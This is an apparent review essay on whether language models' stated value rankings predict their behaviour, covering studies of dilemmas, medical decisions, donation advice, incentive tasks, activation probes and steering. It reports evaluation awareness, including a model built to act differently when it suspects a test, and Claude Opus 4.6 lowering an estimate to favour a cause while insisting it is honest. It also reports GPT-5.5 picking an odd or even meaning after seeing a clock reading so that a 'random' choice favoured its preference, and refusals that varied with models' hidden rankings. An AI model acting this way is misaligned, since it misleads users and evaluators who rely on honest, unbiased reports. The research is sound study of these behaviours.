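The dilemmas also came from Chiu and colleagues, and each puts the model being tested in a specific situation, such as monitoring a clinical trial. A different step used a language model to label the values behind the two possible actions, and people checked the labels. If the model being tested reports a lie that was helping to save a life, that counts as a win for truthfulness over protection and care. The researchers used the results of 3,000 dilemmas to give each value an Elo rating, then converted both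 sets of scores to ranks from 1 to 16 and calculated Spearman's correlation between them.

They did this three times, changing only whether the model could answer "equal" or "it depends":

| Comparing values | Dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May abstain | Must choose | Generally higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
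| May abstain | May abstain | Near zero or negative for many models |

The scoring drops every neutral answer. In the second row, that removes comparisons where the model's preference was weak, so the stated ranking depends more on the pairs where its preference was strong. But it can also leave a value's score based on very few comparisons. A value that wins three of its four decisive comparisons scores 75% and ranks above one that wins 42 of 60, which scores 70%.

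Abstention probably explains much of the collapse in correlation in the third row. Some models abstained in nearly every dilemma. If a model abstains in 98% of them, only 60 choices remain for ordering 16 values, and the resulting order is mostly noise. A correlation near zero therefore mostly means that the model rarely made a choice, which is a sensible response to a hard dilemma. It doesn't mean that the model acts against its stated values.

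The researchers also gave each model its own stated ranking and instructed it always to choose the action supported by the higher value. A model that followed this instruction should have produced a very high correlation. Instead, the correlation often fell, and it fell consistently for the Claude models. The models may have ignored the instruction, or they may have seen different values at stake in the dilemmas than the labels listed. In the second case, the scoring would not detect a ranking even if the model followed it.

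### Decisions with known trade-offs

Medical decisions have less of this ambiguity because the possible errors are easy to define. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of patients and asked them to diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer the decision. The cases covered heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. In a separate request, each model estimated the probability $p$ that the patient had the condition.

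If $c_{FP}$ is the cost of a false alarm, $c_{FN}$ the cost of a missed case and $c_D$ the cost of deferring, the expected costs are

$$\text{diagnose: }(1-p)\,c_{FP}\qquad\text{rule out: }p\,c_{FN}\qquad\text{defer: }c_D$$

A consistent decision-maker picks the lowest. In this invented case, $p$ is 0.1, a false alarm costs 1 and deferring costs 0.5:

| Cost of a missed case | Diagnose | Rule out | Defer | Best choice |
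|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Rule out |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | Defer |

Suppose a model claims that a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm, but rules out the disease when that ratio would favour diagnosing it. The model is acting as if the ratio were lower. Yamin and colleagues asked models what costs they would use, and also found the costs that best explained each model's decisions, using a formula that reduces to the Bradley–Terry model when there are two options. The models tended to overstate how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm, compared with what their decisions implied.

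The next table gives the share of decisions that each set of costs explains:

| Model | Costs the model reported in general | Costs it reported for the specific case | Costs fitted to its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |

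The comparison favours the fitted costs, because Yamin and colleagues measured the match on the same decisions they used for fitting. Some models also deferred almost every time in some settings, which a very low cost of deferring easily explains. Even so, a reported trade-off that matches only a quarter of a model's decisions is a poor guide to them. Llama's small gap isn't a sign of good self-knowledge, since no set of costs explained its decisions well.

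The fitted costs changed with the prompt. When the researchers added the model's own probability estimate to the prompt, the models deferred less, as if deferring had become more costly, even though they had produced those estimates from the same evidence. The share of decisions explained by the newly fitted costs rose to between 85% and 100%. Priorities inferred from behaviour can therefore depend on the prompt, as ratings and paired choices do.

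Behaviour in one setting may predict behaviour in another better than a questionnaire does. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026), models played three games in which a player's own gain can conflict with the good of the group or the environment. Preferences estimated from 15 standard tests did not consistently predict how the models played, but a description fitted to one game partly predicted play in the others. Abels and colleagues point out that a move also depends on how far ahead the player plans and what it expects its partner to do. A model might prefer outcomes that are good for the group and still play selfishly because it planned only one round ahead.

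### Advice, refusals and unrelated tasks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a broader test. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured how five unnamed frontier models ranked possible donation recipients. Each model compared all pairs of 72 recipients, and also ranked 36 of them in a single reply. The two orderings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92. This suggests that asking for a plain ranking gives nearly the same order as pairwise comparisons, at least when the items differ as much as these probably did.

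The researchers then asked the models for advice in separate chats, so the earlier comparisons couldn't influence the answers. When a user asked which of two recipients to donate to, the models' recommendations correlated with their preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

These figures are very high, but the two requests are very similar. A model can answer both "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" by judging which recipient does more good. Its answers could match on that basis alone, without the model wanting either recipient to have the money. The result does show that a preference measured in one chat can shape the advice users get in another, which matters whatever the cause.

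Refusals are a less obvious test of whether a stated ranking predicts behaviour. Models often declined to recommend a recipient, and Slama and colleagues counted how many attempts it took to get an answer. All five models refused more often when the choice involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. The reasons they gave also varied with rank. For three models, "this is a personal decision" made up 51–61% of refusals involving the lowest-ranked quarter of recipients and 96–99% of those involving the highest-ranked quarter. A user who saw only one such refusal could not tell that the model's ranking had affected it.

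The link was much weaker when the task had nothing to do with the recipients. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages and were told in the prompt that correct answers would help the user win money for a named recipient. Two of the five models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to a recipient they ranked highly, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. One model showed some sign of the opposite, and two showed no clear relationship.

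Those correlations describe how regular the pattern is, not how large. For the model with the stronger effect, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred, a difference of about 64 correct answers in 9,427, which no user would notice. On longer tasks that required web searches or hacking skills, the researchers found no significant effect, but they tested only ten recipients per model and could easily have missed a small one.

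Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations for the difference between advice and performance. Helpfulness training may push models to do every task well, whatever they think of the beneficiary. Or the preferences may be learned associations, strong enough to order a list but too shallow to affect unrelated work. The researchers kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so their results give little evidence of what a model would do if it first thought about who would benefit.

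### Preferred outcomes as incentives

The reading task already offered a small incentive. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) focuses on incentives, and uses tasks where quality can vary more than in a yes-or-no answer.

The researchers began by fitting rankings for seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The models chose between pairs of outcomes in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and enacting political policies. The researchers fitted the rankings with Thurstone's formula and set aside 5% of the pairs to test them. On average, the rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices in those pairs, and the lowest figure for any model in any area was 88.9%.

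Some of those choices were easy, since saving 1,000 people is clearly better than saving one. But the accuracy still averaged 92.1% on choices between policies, which have no such numbers to compare. By the usual standard, these models had coherent preferences.

Next, the models wrote essays, summaries of research proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described each task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, a model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other models judged the pair without seeing the promised outcomes. The researchers ran several further comparisons with the same tasks and judges:

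| Entry written with | Compared with | How often it won, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome as the prize | A dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| A preferred outcome as the prize | Funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% |
| An explicit instruction to make a great effort | No such instruction | 76.8% |
| "You are world-class" at the task | "You are skilled" at the task | 61.2% |
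| A harmful outcome as the prize | No stated prize | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance, and its confidence interval ends at 53.6%, far below the effect of asking for effort. Offering outcomes that were further apart in the ranking didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason first, which Zhou and Ackerman tried on the essays. The effort instruction improved the models' work, so they weren't already writing as well as they could.

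The effect of that instruction is hard to interpret, however, because it made the failure reports about 66 words longer on average and the essays about 17 words longer, and the judges tended to prefer longer entries. The instruction may also have worked by telling the model what kind of text to produce, rather than by giving it a reason to try. The comparison shows that the models could do better work and that the judges could detect it, but not that anything motivates these models the way a prize motivates a person.

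A second objection is that the models may not have taken the prize seriously. In *Do LLMs have desires*, an online discussion of the experiment, one commenter said it is hard to convince a model that lives depend on an essay while keeping the task realistic. The reply was that stronger cues would also reveal to the model what the researchers want to see. Both points seem right, and they limit what any such experiment can show.

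Models did, however, write worse entries when the prize would fund something harmful, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals, so a stated consequence can affect quality. The researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and used the same causes for every model. The drop could therefore be a partial refusal learned in training, or it could mean that strong aversions affect a model's work while milder preferences don't. Including the harmful causes in each model's fitted ranking would help separate these explanations.

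### Why both results can hold

A paired comparison asks the model directly about two outcomes, so its choices are predictable if it evaluates outcomes consistently. In the essay competition, the outcome appears only as one line of background to a request about something else. It affects the essay only if the model's evaluation also changes how it writes, and a model can evaluate outcomes consistently without this happening.

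The two results therefore bear on different meanings of "preference". If a preference is a consistent evaluation, the 94.4% is strong evidence that these models have preferences. If it is a tendency to recommend or choose one thing over another, the donation advice and the choices between questions that models then had to answer also support the claim that they have preferences. If it is a goal that a model will work harder to achieve, the competition results count against that claim, at least for these models and tasks.

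A model could have strong goals even if the quality of its work doesn't vary with them, as is true of some people. A conscientious translator may care deeply about pandas and still translate just as carefully for a client who doesn't. Training in helpfulness could have a similar effect on a model, so that its priorities would show in what it recommends and agrees to do but not in how well it works.

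Zhou and Ackerman conclude that worrying preferences found in paired comparisons aren't necessarily a safety concern. That is fair if the concern is that a model will work harder for causes it prefers. But a model can affect the world without working harder if it recommends its favourite cause to everyone who asks.

### When the test misses the priority

A gap between a ranking and behaviour can also come from how researchers measure the behaviour. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) shows this in people. It used existing data on 1,396 people who had rated how important seven qualities of AI answers were to them, such as being factual, creative or safe. The same people then talked with chatbots and scored a total of 29,347 answers.

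If stated priorities matter, people who put factual answers first should reward them more than other people do. To test this, the researchers first used simple features of the text. They counted numbers and capitalised words to measure how factual and informative an answer was, and phrases of caution to measure how safe it was. By this measure, the average effect of stated priorities was 0.00 rating points.

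The researchers then averaged how factual, creative or safe other participants had found each model's answers. This time the average effect was 0.85 points, and the confidence interval excluded zero. People who cared more about a quality gave higher scores to models that others saw as strong in that quality. The effect disappeared when the researchers matched each priority with the wrong quality, so it didn't just reflect some people's preference for better models in general.

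The people and their priorities were the same in both analyses, so the first result probably arose because capitalised words are a bad measure of what people mean by "factual". If Chen and colleagues had stopped after the first analysis, they might have concluded that people don't know what they want from a chatbot.

Even the second effect was much smaller than the effect of length, which the survey did not cover. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others in its conversation scored about 5.6 points higher. The importance of length varied from person to person, and people's specific remarks were a better guide to this than their general priorities. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations rewarded length less in later ones. The study is limited because the chatbots date from 2023 and the comparison of measures was not planned in advance. Averaging many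 opinions also makes the second measure steadier than a word count, which may account for part of its advantage.

In research on models, a failed prediction therefore has at least two explanations. In *Mind the Gap*, the value labels on each action serve the same purpose as the capitalised words. If a model sees an action as protecting a patient but the action is labelled "privacy", the model's choices will seem to contradict its ranking. The essay competition has a different weakness, because good writing is a very indirect sign of caring about the prize.

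### What B's first place should predict

The behaviour that a top score for question B should predict depends first on what the model was asked. If it was asked to rank the questions by importance, it should favour B when advising others on what to study or fund. If it was asked to rank them by what it would like to work on, it should favour B when choosing its own tasks.

Suppose the request was about importance, and that B came first and C (on mathematical proof) much lower. These are reasonable predictions for each kind of behaviour:

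| Behaviour | Prediction if the ranking carries over | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The model recommends funding research on suffering over research on proofs | It recommends both about equally, or favours proofs |
| Decisions | It accepts larger costs to reduce suffering than models that rank B lower | It makes the same trade-offs as those models |
| Unrelated tasks | It does slightly better work when the benefit goes to research on suffering | It does equally good work whoever benefits |
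| Incentives | It writes better entries when the prize is less suffering | The prize makes no difference |

If B's place didn't even predict advice, it would be hard to say what the score meant outside the original chat. A failure on unrelated tasks or incentives would be less serious, and also much less surprising, since the models in both studies mostly showed little or no effect there. It would be evidence that the model doesn't strive to reduce suffering, though the model could still consider suffering important.

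A model's choice in a dilemma depends partly on the stakes, which the researcher sets. To test B against D (on AI safety), for example, a researcher might describe a hospital that could relieve patients' pain with an AI system nobody has finished testing. Almost any model will wait if the pain is mild and the system is dangerous, and almost any model will go ahead if the pain is terrible and the risk is small. The percentage of choices that favour relieving pain therefore means little by itself. The researcher should give the same dilemmas to models that rank D above B, and see whether they wait more often than models that rank B above D. People who haven't seen the rankings should also judge which action does more to reduce suffering, so that the test doesn't depend on a single label.

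One question can't establish a relationship between ranking and advice, either. B's rank might match the model's advice only because nearly every chatbot recommends reducing suffering. Slama and colleagues could test the link properly because they had 72 recipients, from the most to the least preferred. With a pool of 20 questions, a researcher could write a matching funding choice for each and check whether the whole ranking predicts the advice. As with self-reports, the most useful cases would be those where the model differs from other models, for instance by ranking C unusually high and also recommending research on proofs unusually often.

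## What would make a score evidence of an internal priority

Suppose that question B, on reducing suffering, has passed every test so far. The step from its score of 10 to an internal priority then rests on five premises:

1. The ordering is stable, so B comes first in repeated runs.
2. The format doesn't produce it, so B also wins in paired comparisons and reworded requests.
3. It is specific to this model, so other models rank B lower.
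4. It predicts choices, so the model picks B when it must answer the question it picks.
5. A lasting internal state causes both the score and the choices.

The first four can hold without the fifth. Suppose a developer trains a model on conversations in which it says it cares about suffering, and separately rewards it for thorough answers to people in distress. The model may then score B highly and choose it often because of two unrelated habits. Later training could change what the model says about itself without changing its choices.

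If a single state produces both the scores and the choices, weakening it should lower B's score and make the model choose B less often. A correlation between scores and choices can't establish the fifth premise, so a researcher has to change the suspected cause and check whether both change. The two don't always change together. When Atkinson and colleagues trained priorities into a model, its choices reflected them well before it could report them.

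The state also has to last from one chat to the next. If a prompt tells the model to answer as a humanitarian, a state inside the model may well raise B's score and steer the model's choices for the rest of that chat. But if the state disappears in the next chat, it isn't a priority of the model.

### Rival causes of a high score

At least five things could produce B's 10. They differ in what should happen when a researcher changes the prompt, the persona or the stage of training:

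| Cause of B's score | Different prompt | Different persona | Different training stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering is a common topic in the training text | B stays high if the new wording calls up similar text | B changes to fit what such characters usually say | B is already high before post-training |
| Post-training taught the model to say it cares about suffering | B falls when the request isn't about the model itself | B falls, because the answer belongs to the assistant | B rises with post-training |
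| The answer suits the apparent reader or a suspected test | B changes with who seems to be asking, and why | B depends on whether the character wants to impress | The effect probably grows with post-training |
| The prompt sets a persona that cares about suffering | B falls once that instruction is gone | B falls | B changes little, as long as the model can play the part |
| The model represents reducing suffering as valuable, and this steers it | Scores and choices both stay high | Both stay high, or both fall together | Both change together |

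These causes can combine. Training on text about suffering could lead a model to represent relieving suffering as valuable, and post-training could strengthen that representation. People learn their values too, so showing that B's score came from training doesn't show that the model lacks a priority. The fifth premise depends on what produces the score now and whether the same thing produces the model's choices.

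An informal post on an online forum shows how hard it is to separate such causes. Its author asked several chatbots, including Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and OLMo 3 32B, whether anything matters, using long prompts that called for unbiased reasoning from evidence. They tended to answer that some things do matter, above all suffering, wellbeing and consciousness. They gave more existentialist or nihilistic replies when asked only "Does anything matter?"

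The author doubts that harmlessness training explains the longer answers, because a version of Mistral that will explain how to build a bomb gave much the same answers. This is reasonable evidence against one kind of safety training as the cause, but the model had still learned to behave as an assistant. The author acknowledges that ruling out the explanation would require testing base models, or perhaps a model whose post-training covered only reasoning.

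The author also rejects the idea that the models repeat what their training text most often says about what matters, arguing that the short and long prompts would then have produced similar answers. This argument is less convincing, because the text that usually follows a page of careful philosophical instructions is different from the text that follows a three-word question, so common training text could explain both results. Some of the long prompts also told the model to answer as a rational, unbiased philosopher, so the persona is another possible cause.

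The author thinks the most plausible explanation is that the models reason about how the world works and conclude that suffering matters. Even if that is right, a model could reach that conclusion without giving suffering any weight in its choices. The post covers only about 20 to 30 exchanges across several models and prompts, and the author calls the findings preliminary. It offers a useful list of hypotheses, but the sample is much too small to show which is right.

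### Answers that make a good impression

People who fill in a personality questionnaire often give the answers that make them look good, which psychologists call *socially desirable responding*. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) measured how much models can do this. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered as each of 50 invented people with known personalities, once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression.

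When the models rated 60 statements one at a time, the second instruction significantly shifted all five personality traits in the flattering direction for all nine models, 45 shifts in total. The researchers then arranged the same statements in 30 pairs, pairing statements that sound equally desirable. With the pairs, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant, because a model can't make itself look better by choosing between two equally desirable statements. The pairs recovered the invented personalities somewhat less accurately, but they also collected only half as many answers.

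The study shows what models do when someone tells them to look good. A user who asks for scores gives no such instruction, so we can't assume the scores would shift by the same amount. Still, Okada and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Salecha and colleagues that models shift towards desirable answers when they detect a personality test. Models' predictions about themselves also shift in a flattering direction.

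Paired comparison alone doesn't solve this problem for the pool of questions. Caring about suffering makes a better impression than caring about mathematical proof, so a model could choose B over C to look good. Its choice between B and F, which is about preventing wars, is more informative because both sound admirable. A researcher could ask people how good it would look for an AI to choose each question, and give the most weight to pairs with similar ratings. However, if a model really does put admirable ends first, matched pairs would show less of that priority.

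### Suspected tests

A request to score one's own questions from 1 to 10 resembles a test. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's tendency to notice signs of a test, which may change its behaviour. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for it in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They trained linear probes on each model's internal activity as it read 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair presented the model as talking to a real user, and the other presented it as talking to an AI evaluator.

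The researchers then tried the probes on real conversations and on prompts from an honesty test. At each network's best layer, a probe ordered a random pair of these prompts correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. However, the models rarely mentioned being tested. A judging model found no sign of it in at least 93.9% of each model's replies. The probe's reading correlated only weakly with whether a reply mentioned a test, with correlations below 0.19.

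That correlation is low partly because nearly every reply gets a zero, which leaves little to predict. The honesty prompts also differ from ordinary chat in ways besides being a test, and the probes may respond to some of those differences. Still, it is fairly safe to conclude that a model may have noticed signs of a test even if its reply doesn't mention one. In the OLMo models, the distinction was already present before post-training and became clearer with the first stage of it. So Heidari and colleagues give no reason to assume that a base model's answers would be free of this influence.

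The simplest check is to vary how the prompt describes the situation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tried this on a *model organism*, a model that researchers build to have a particular trait. In apparent tests, this model showed a marker behaviour without mentioning the tests. The marker became more common when the model was told that the scenario was an evaluation, and almost disappeared when it was told that the scenario was not an evaluation. Telling the model that it was in deployment reduced the marker much less, perhaps because a deployed model can also be under evaluation. Ordinary models may be less sensitive to these statements, but a researcher scoring B could try all three in separate prompts.

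A model that suspects a test could also hide a value instead of exaggerating it. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate things such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The user also asked for the most accurate estimate possible. Most models' estimates still leaned towards the good cause.

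In one example, the good cause would benefit only if Claude Opus 4.6 estimated a figure below 40 million. In the summary of its reasoning, the model starts at 54 million and lowers its estimate in steps to 36 million, while insisting that the estimate is honest. A model that suspected its honesty was being tested might resist favoring the good cause, and the researchers would then see less of the value behind that preference.

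### Scores that predict supposedly random choices

Another experiment by Betley and colleagues bears more directly on scores. Models scored 100 leisure activities from 0 (strongly dislike) to 100 (strongly prefer). In new chats, a group of friends in Los Angeles who couldn't agree on plans asked the model to pick one of two activities completely at random, ignoring any preferences. Each model made 10,000 picks.

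For GPT-5.5, the scores correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked each activity. Giving it tools that could supply real randomness reduced the effect:

| What GPT-5.5 could use | Correlation between its scores and its picks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.82 |
| A clock accurate to a millionth of a second | 0.53 |
| A fair coin flip | 0.14 |

When the model used the clock, it often decided what an odd or even reading meant only after seeing the reading, which let it choose the activity it had scored higher. A coin flip makes this harder, since heads naturally means the first option. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting.

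In an ordinary choice between two questions, a model may pick B because it has just been asked for its preference and B is a suitable answer. Here the model was told to ignore its preferences, so following the instruction would have produced no correlation. The result is therefore better evidence of a shared cause than most matches between scores and choices.

But the shared cause may not be a preference of the model's own. The activities with low scores tended to be risky, costly or divisive, so the model could have been steering the friends towards activities likely to be good for them. The researchers collected separate scores for the users' welfare and found that the preference scores usually explained the picks better, but the two sets of scores were too closely related to rule this explanation out. Familiarity might also matter, if models give common activities both higher scores and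 more of their supposedly random picks.

The same design would work for the pool of questions. A user could ask the model to choose at random between B and C for a discussion group, many times and in both orders. If the model chose B much more often than C, it would be less likely that B had scored high because it seemed a suitable answer.

Betley and colleagues also report an exploratory experiment in which models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. In the essay competitions, however, a preferred prize made no detectable difference.

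### A representation of preference inside the network

All of this evidence comes from models' answers. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked inside the network for an *evaluative representation*, which tracks how favourable something is to the model in its current situation. For example, calling ice cream good is an evaluation, while calling it cold is a description.

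They used two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B, and a pool of 6,000 tasks, including real user requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests. Each model chose which of two tasks to complete, over many pairs, and the researchers fitted a utility $\mu$ to each task. They then recorded the network's internal activity $x$, a long list of numbers, at the end of the user's message, and trained a linear probe to predict the utility from it:

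$$\hat\mu=w\cdot x+b$$

The weights $w$ define a direction in the space of possible activity. The researchers call this direction the *preference vector*. The further a task's activity lies along it, the higher the task's predicted utility.

On tasks it hadn't seen, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic out of training and tested the probe on it, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. A probe that worked from a separate program's summary of each task's text did worse, so the network's activity held information about the choices that the summary lacked.

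A probe that predicts a model's choices could be detecting properties that merely accompany a preference. To test this, Gilg and colleagues kept the tasks the same and changed the model's preferences. Adding an instruction such as "you adore cheese" shifted both the model's choices and the probe's readings, and the two shifts correlated at about 0.95 for tasks related to the instruction's subject. In another test, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography so that the character either liked or disliked something. From the "dislike" version to the "like" version, the matching task rose more than any of the 49 others in 36 of 40 cases on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

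### Whether changing the representation changes choices

To test for causation, the researchers *steered* the model, which means changing its internal activity while it runs. They added the preference vector to the activity at every word of one task and subtracted it at every word of the other:

$$x_{\text{task 1}}\to x+c\,m\,\hat w,\qquad x_{\text{task 2}}\to x-c\,m\,\hat w$$

Here $\hat w$ is the vector scaled to length 1, $m$ is the usual size of the activity, and $c$ sets the strength. On Gemma, moving $c$ from −0.06 to +0.06 raised the chance that the model chose task 1 from about 1% to about 99%. This also worked on pairs with one harmful and one harmless task. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

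This is the strongest evidence yet that something inside a model both represents a preference and drives the model's choices. But the same methods produced no comparable effect on Qwen, even though the probe predicted Qwen's choices better. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Qwen's different architecture may be the reason. They also chose the range of strengths for Gemma after seeing the results, and they don't claim that the vector is the only direction that tracks preferences.

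It is also unclear what the vector represents. It separated true statements from false ones without being trained to, which might mean that the assistant prefers truth or that the vector represents something broader, such as approval. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence doesn't rule out every explanation based on following instructions or on how prominent a task is in the prompt.

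The fifth premise requires one state to affect both scores and choices, and the study has only a little evidence on scores. In a few example conversations, the researchers steered Gemma along the same vector while it rated its willingness from 1 to 10. Its answers ranged from 0 at one extreme of steering to 12 at the other, so the vector can change a reported number as well as a choice. But both answers lie outside the scale, which suggests that steering this strong disrupts the reply, and a few examples can't show how reliable the effect is.

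A fuller test for B would use steering weak enough to keep the model's answers normal. The researcher would steer on the words of B and, in separate new chats, ask the model to score B, to choose between B and C, and to predict which question most people would call more important. If the model scores B higher and chooses it more often while its prediction stays the same, the result supports a state that affects both what the model reports and what it does. If the prediction also shifts toward B, the vector probably represents importance or approval in general. If only the choice changes, the score has some other cause.

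### Whose preference it is

Gilg and colleagues also had Gemma play six characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and a cruel character they call "evil", and fitted separate utilities to each. The evil character's utilities correlated with the ordinary assistant's at −0.15, so the predictions of a probe that tracked only the assistant's preferences should have had a slightly negative correlation with the evil character's utilities. But when they applied the probe trained on the assistant to the network's activity during the evil role, the correlation was +0.24.

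That is a weak correlation, explaining about 6% of the variation. But in all 42 pairings of one character's probe with another character's choices, the probe did better than the similarity between the characters' tastes would predict. Steering with the assistant's vector also changed every character's choices. On average, the chance of choosing the favoured task went from about 5% to about 95%. Even the evil character chose a harmless task when the researchers steered towards it, which is hard to explain if the vector only strengthens obedience to the persona prompt.

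So Gemma seems to reuse some of the same machinery to represent each character's preferences, even though the preferences differ. If this is right, finding the preference vector doesn't show that the model values reducing suffering under every persona. A model playing the mathematician might represent C as better than B using partly the same vector.

This sharing seems limited. When the researchers trained a sadistic character into Qwen instead of describing it in a prompt, probes hardly transferred between that character and the assistant, with correlations of −0.10 and +0.05. But for eleven characters that others had trained into the small Llama 3.1 8B, the assistant's probe beat the comparison based on similar tastes. The difference could come from the model, its size or the kind of training.

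Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a single set of preferences beneath a model's personas. Some writers describe personas as masks that one underlying agent wears, and if that agent had preferences of its own, one might expect to find traces of them under every character. Instead, each probe's errors leaned towards the character it was trained on, and probes trained on other characters showed no special lean towards the assistant.

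B's high score is therefore better evidence about the assistant persona than about anything underlying it. That persona can still be quite stable. With no persona prompt, Gemma's utilities correlated at 0.975 with those it produced when told it was a helpful assistant. An internal priority of the assistant could last as long as the model plays that role, which for most users is all the time.

### Whether a disposition to choose is enough

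Philosophers disagree about whether the fifth premise is needed. *Dispositionalists* think that wanting something consists of having the right tendencies across many actual and possible situations. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes this as a very popular account of desire and notes that even Schroeder, who opposes it, calls it the standard theory. Wang and colleagues use a version of it when they define preferences as stable dispositions to choose certain kinds of task. By that definition, a model that reliably picks B over the alternatives prefers B, whatever produces the choice.

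This view is attractive partly because it treats models and people alike. We can conclude that a friend prefers tea to coffee without inspecting her brain. The view also gives researchers something to measure before they work out how the network works.

The other side holds that B's wins show a preference only if the model evaluates B favourably and chooses it for that reason. An actor who plays a miser every night reliably refuses to give money away on stage, but he may be generous at home. Similarly, Gemini had a stable disposition to "put first" whichever city came first in the alphabet, but it would be odd to call that a preference for those cities.

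Dispositionalists can reply that both examples cover too few situations. The actor behaves differently offstage, and Gemini's rule disappeared when researchers reworded the request. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) therefore treats whether language models have *robust* dispositions to act as a central question. Requiring robustness brings the two sides closer, because a disposition that survives changes of wording, setting and stakes probably has a fairly general cause. They still disagree about a model that passes every behavioural test through a vast collection of separate habits. A dispositionalist would say the model has the preference, while a defender of the causal view would say it only behaves as if it did.

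Another objection is that a preference must belong to someone. If a model's choices come from several orderings, as Chawla and colleagues suggest, then "the model prefers B" may describe an average that no single agent holds. They claim only that models behave as if they had such orderings, and they don't propose a mechanism. But people are inconsistent too, and few would say that someone who is cautious at work and reckless at weekends has no preferences. Some unity seems necessary, but neither side has a clear rule for how much. The persona results suggest a partial answer, which is to attribute the preference to the assistant rather than to the whole network.

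A well-tested disposition is enough to predict what a model will do in a familiar setting, so the choice between accounts matters less there. The cause matters more when conditions change. If B wins because of a representation that also guides advice and decisions, that representation should also influence the model in situations nobody has tested. There is little reason to expect this if B wins because of a stock answer and an unrelated habit. The first section's definition of an internal priority includes a lasting state, so it requires the fifth premise. Someone who rejects that premise could still say that the model prefers B in the dispositional sense.

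### Preferences and consciousness

None of this shows whether a model feels anything. *AI Wellbeing* distinguishes *narrow* dispositionalism, which requires only tendencies to act and think in certain ways, from *wide* dispositionalism, which also includes tendencies to have conscious experiences. A model could have a priority in the narrow sense without having any experiences. To tell whether it has one in the wide sense, we would first have to know whether it can have experiences, and no ranking of questions can show that. Wang and colleagues set the issue aside by limiting their claims to behaviour.

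Gilg and colleagues, who are interested in AI welfare, point out that some theories treat evaluative representations as necessary for experiences that feel good or bad. Those theories don't treat them as sufficient, and the researchers say their experiments test neither consciousness nor welfare. A model may represent reducing suffering as valuable without being able to suffer, just as it may rank A ("Am I conscious?") first without being conscious.
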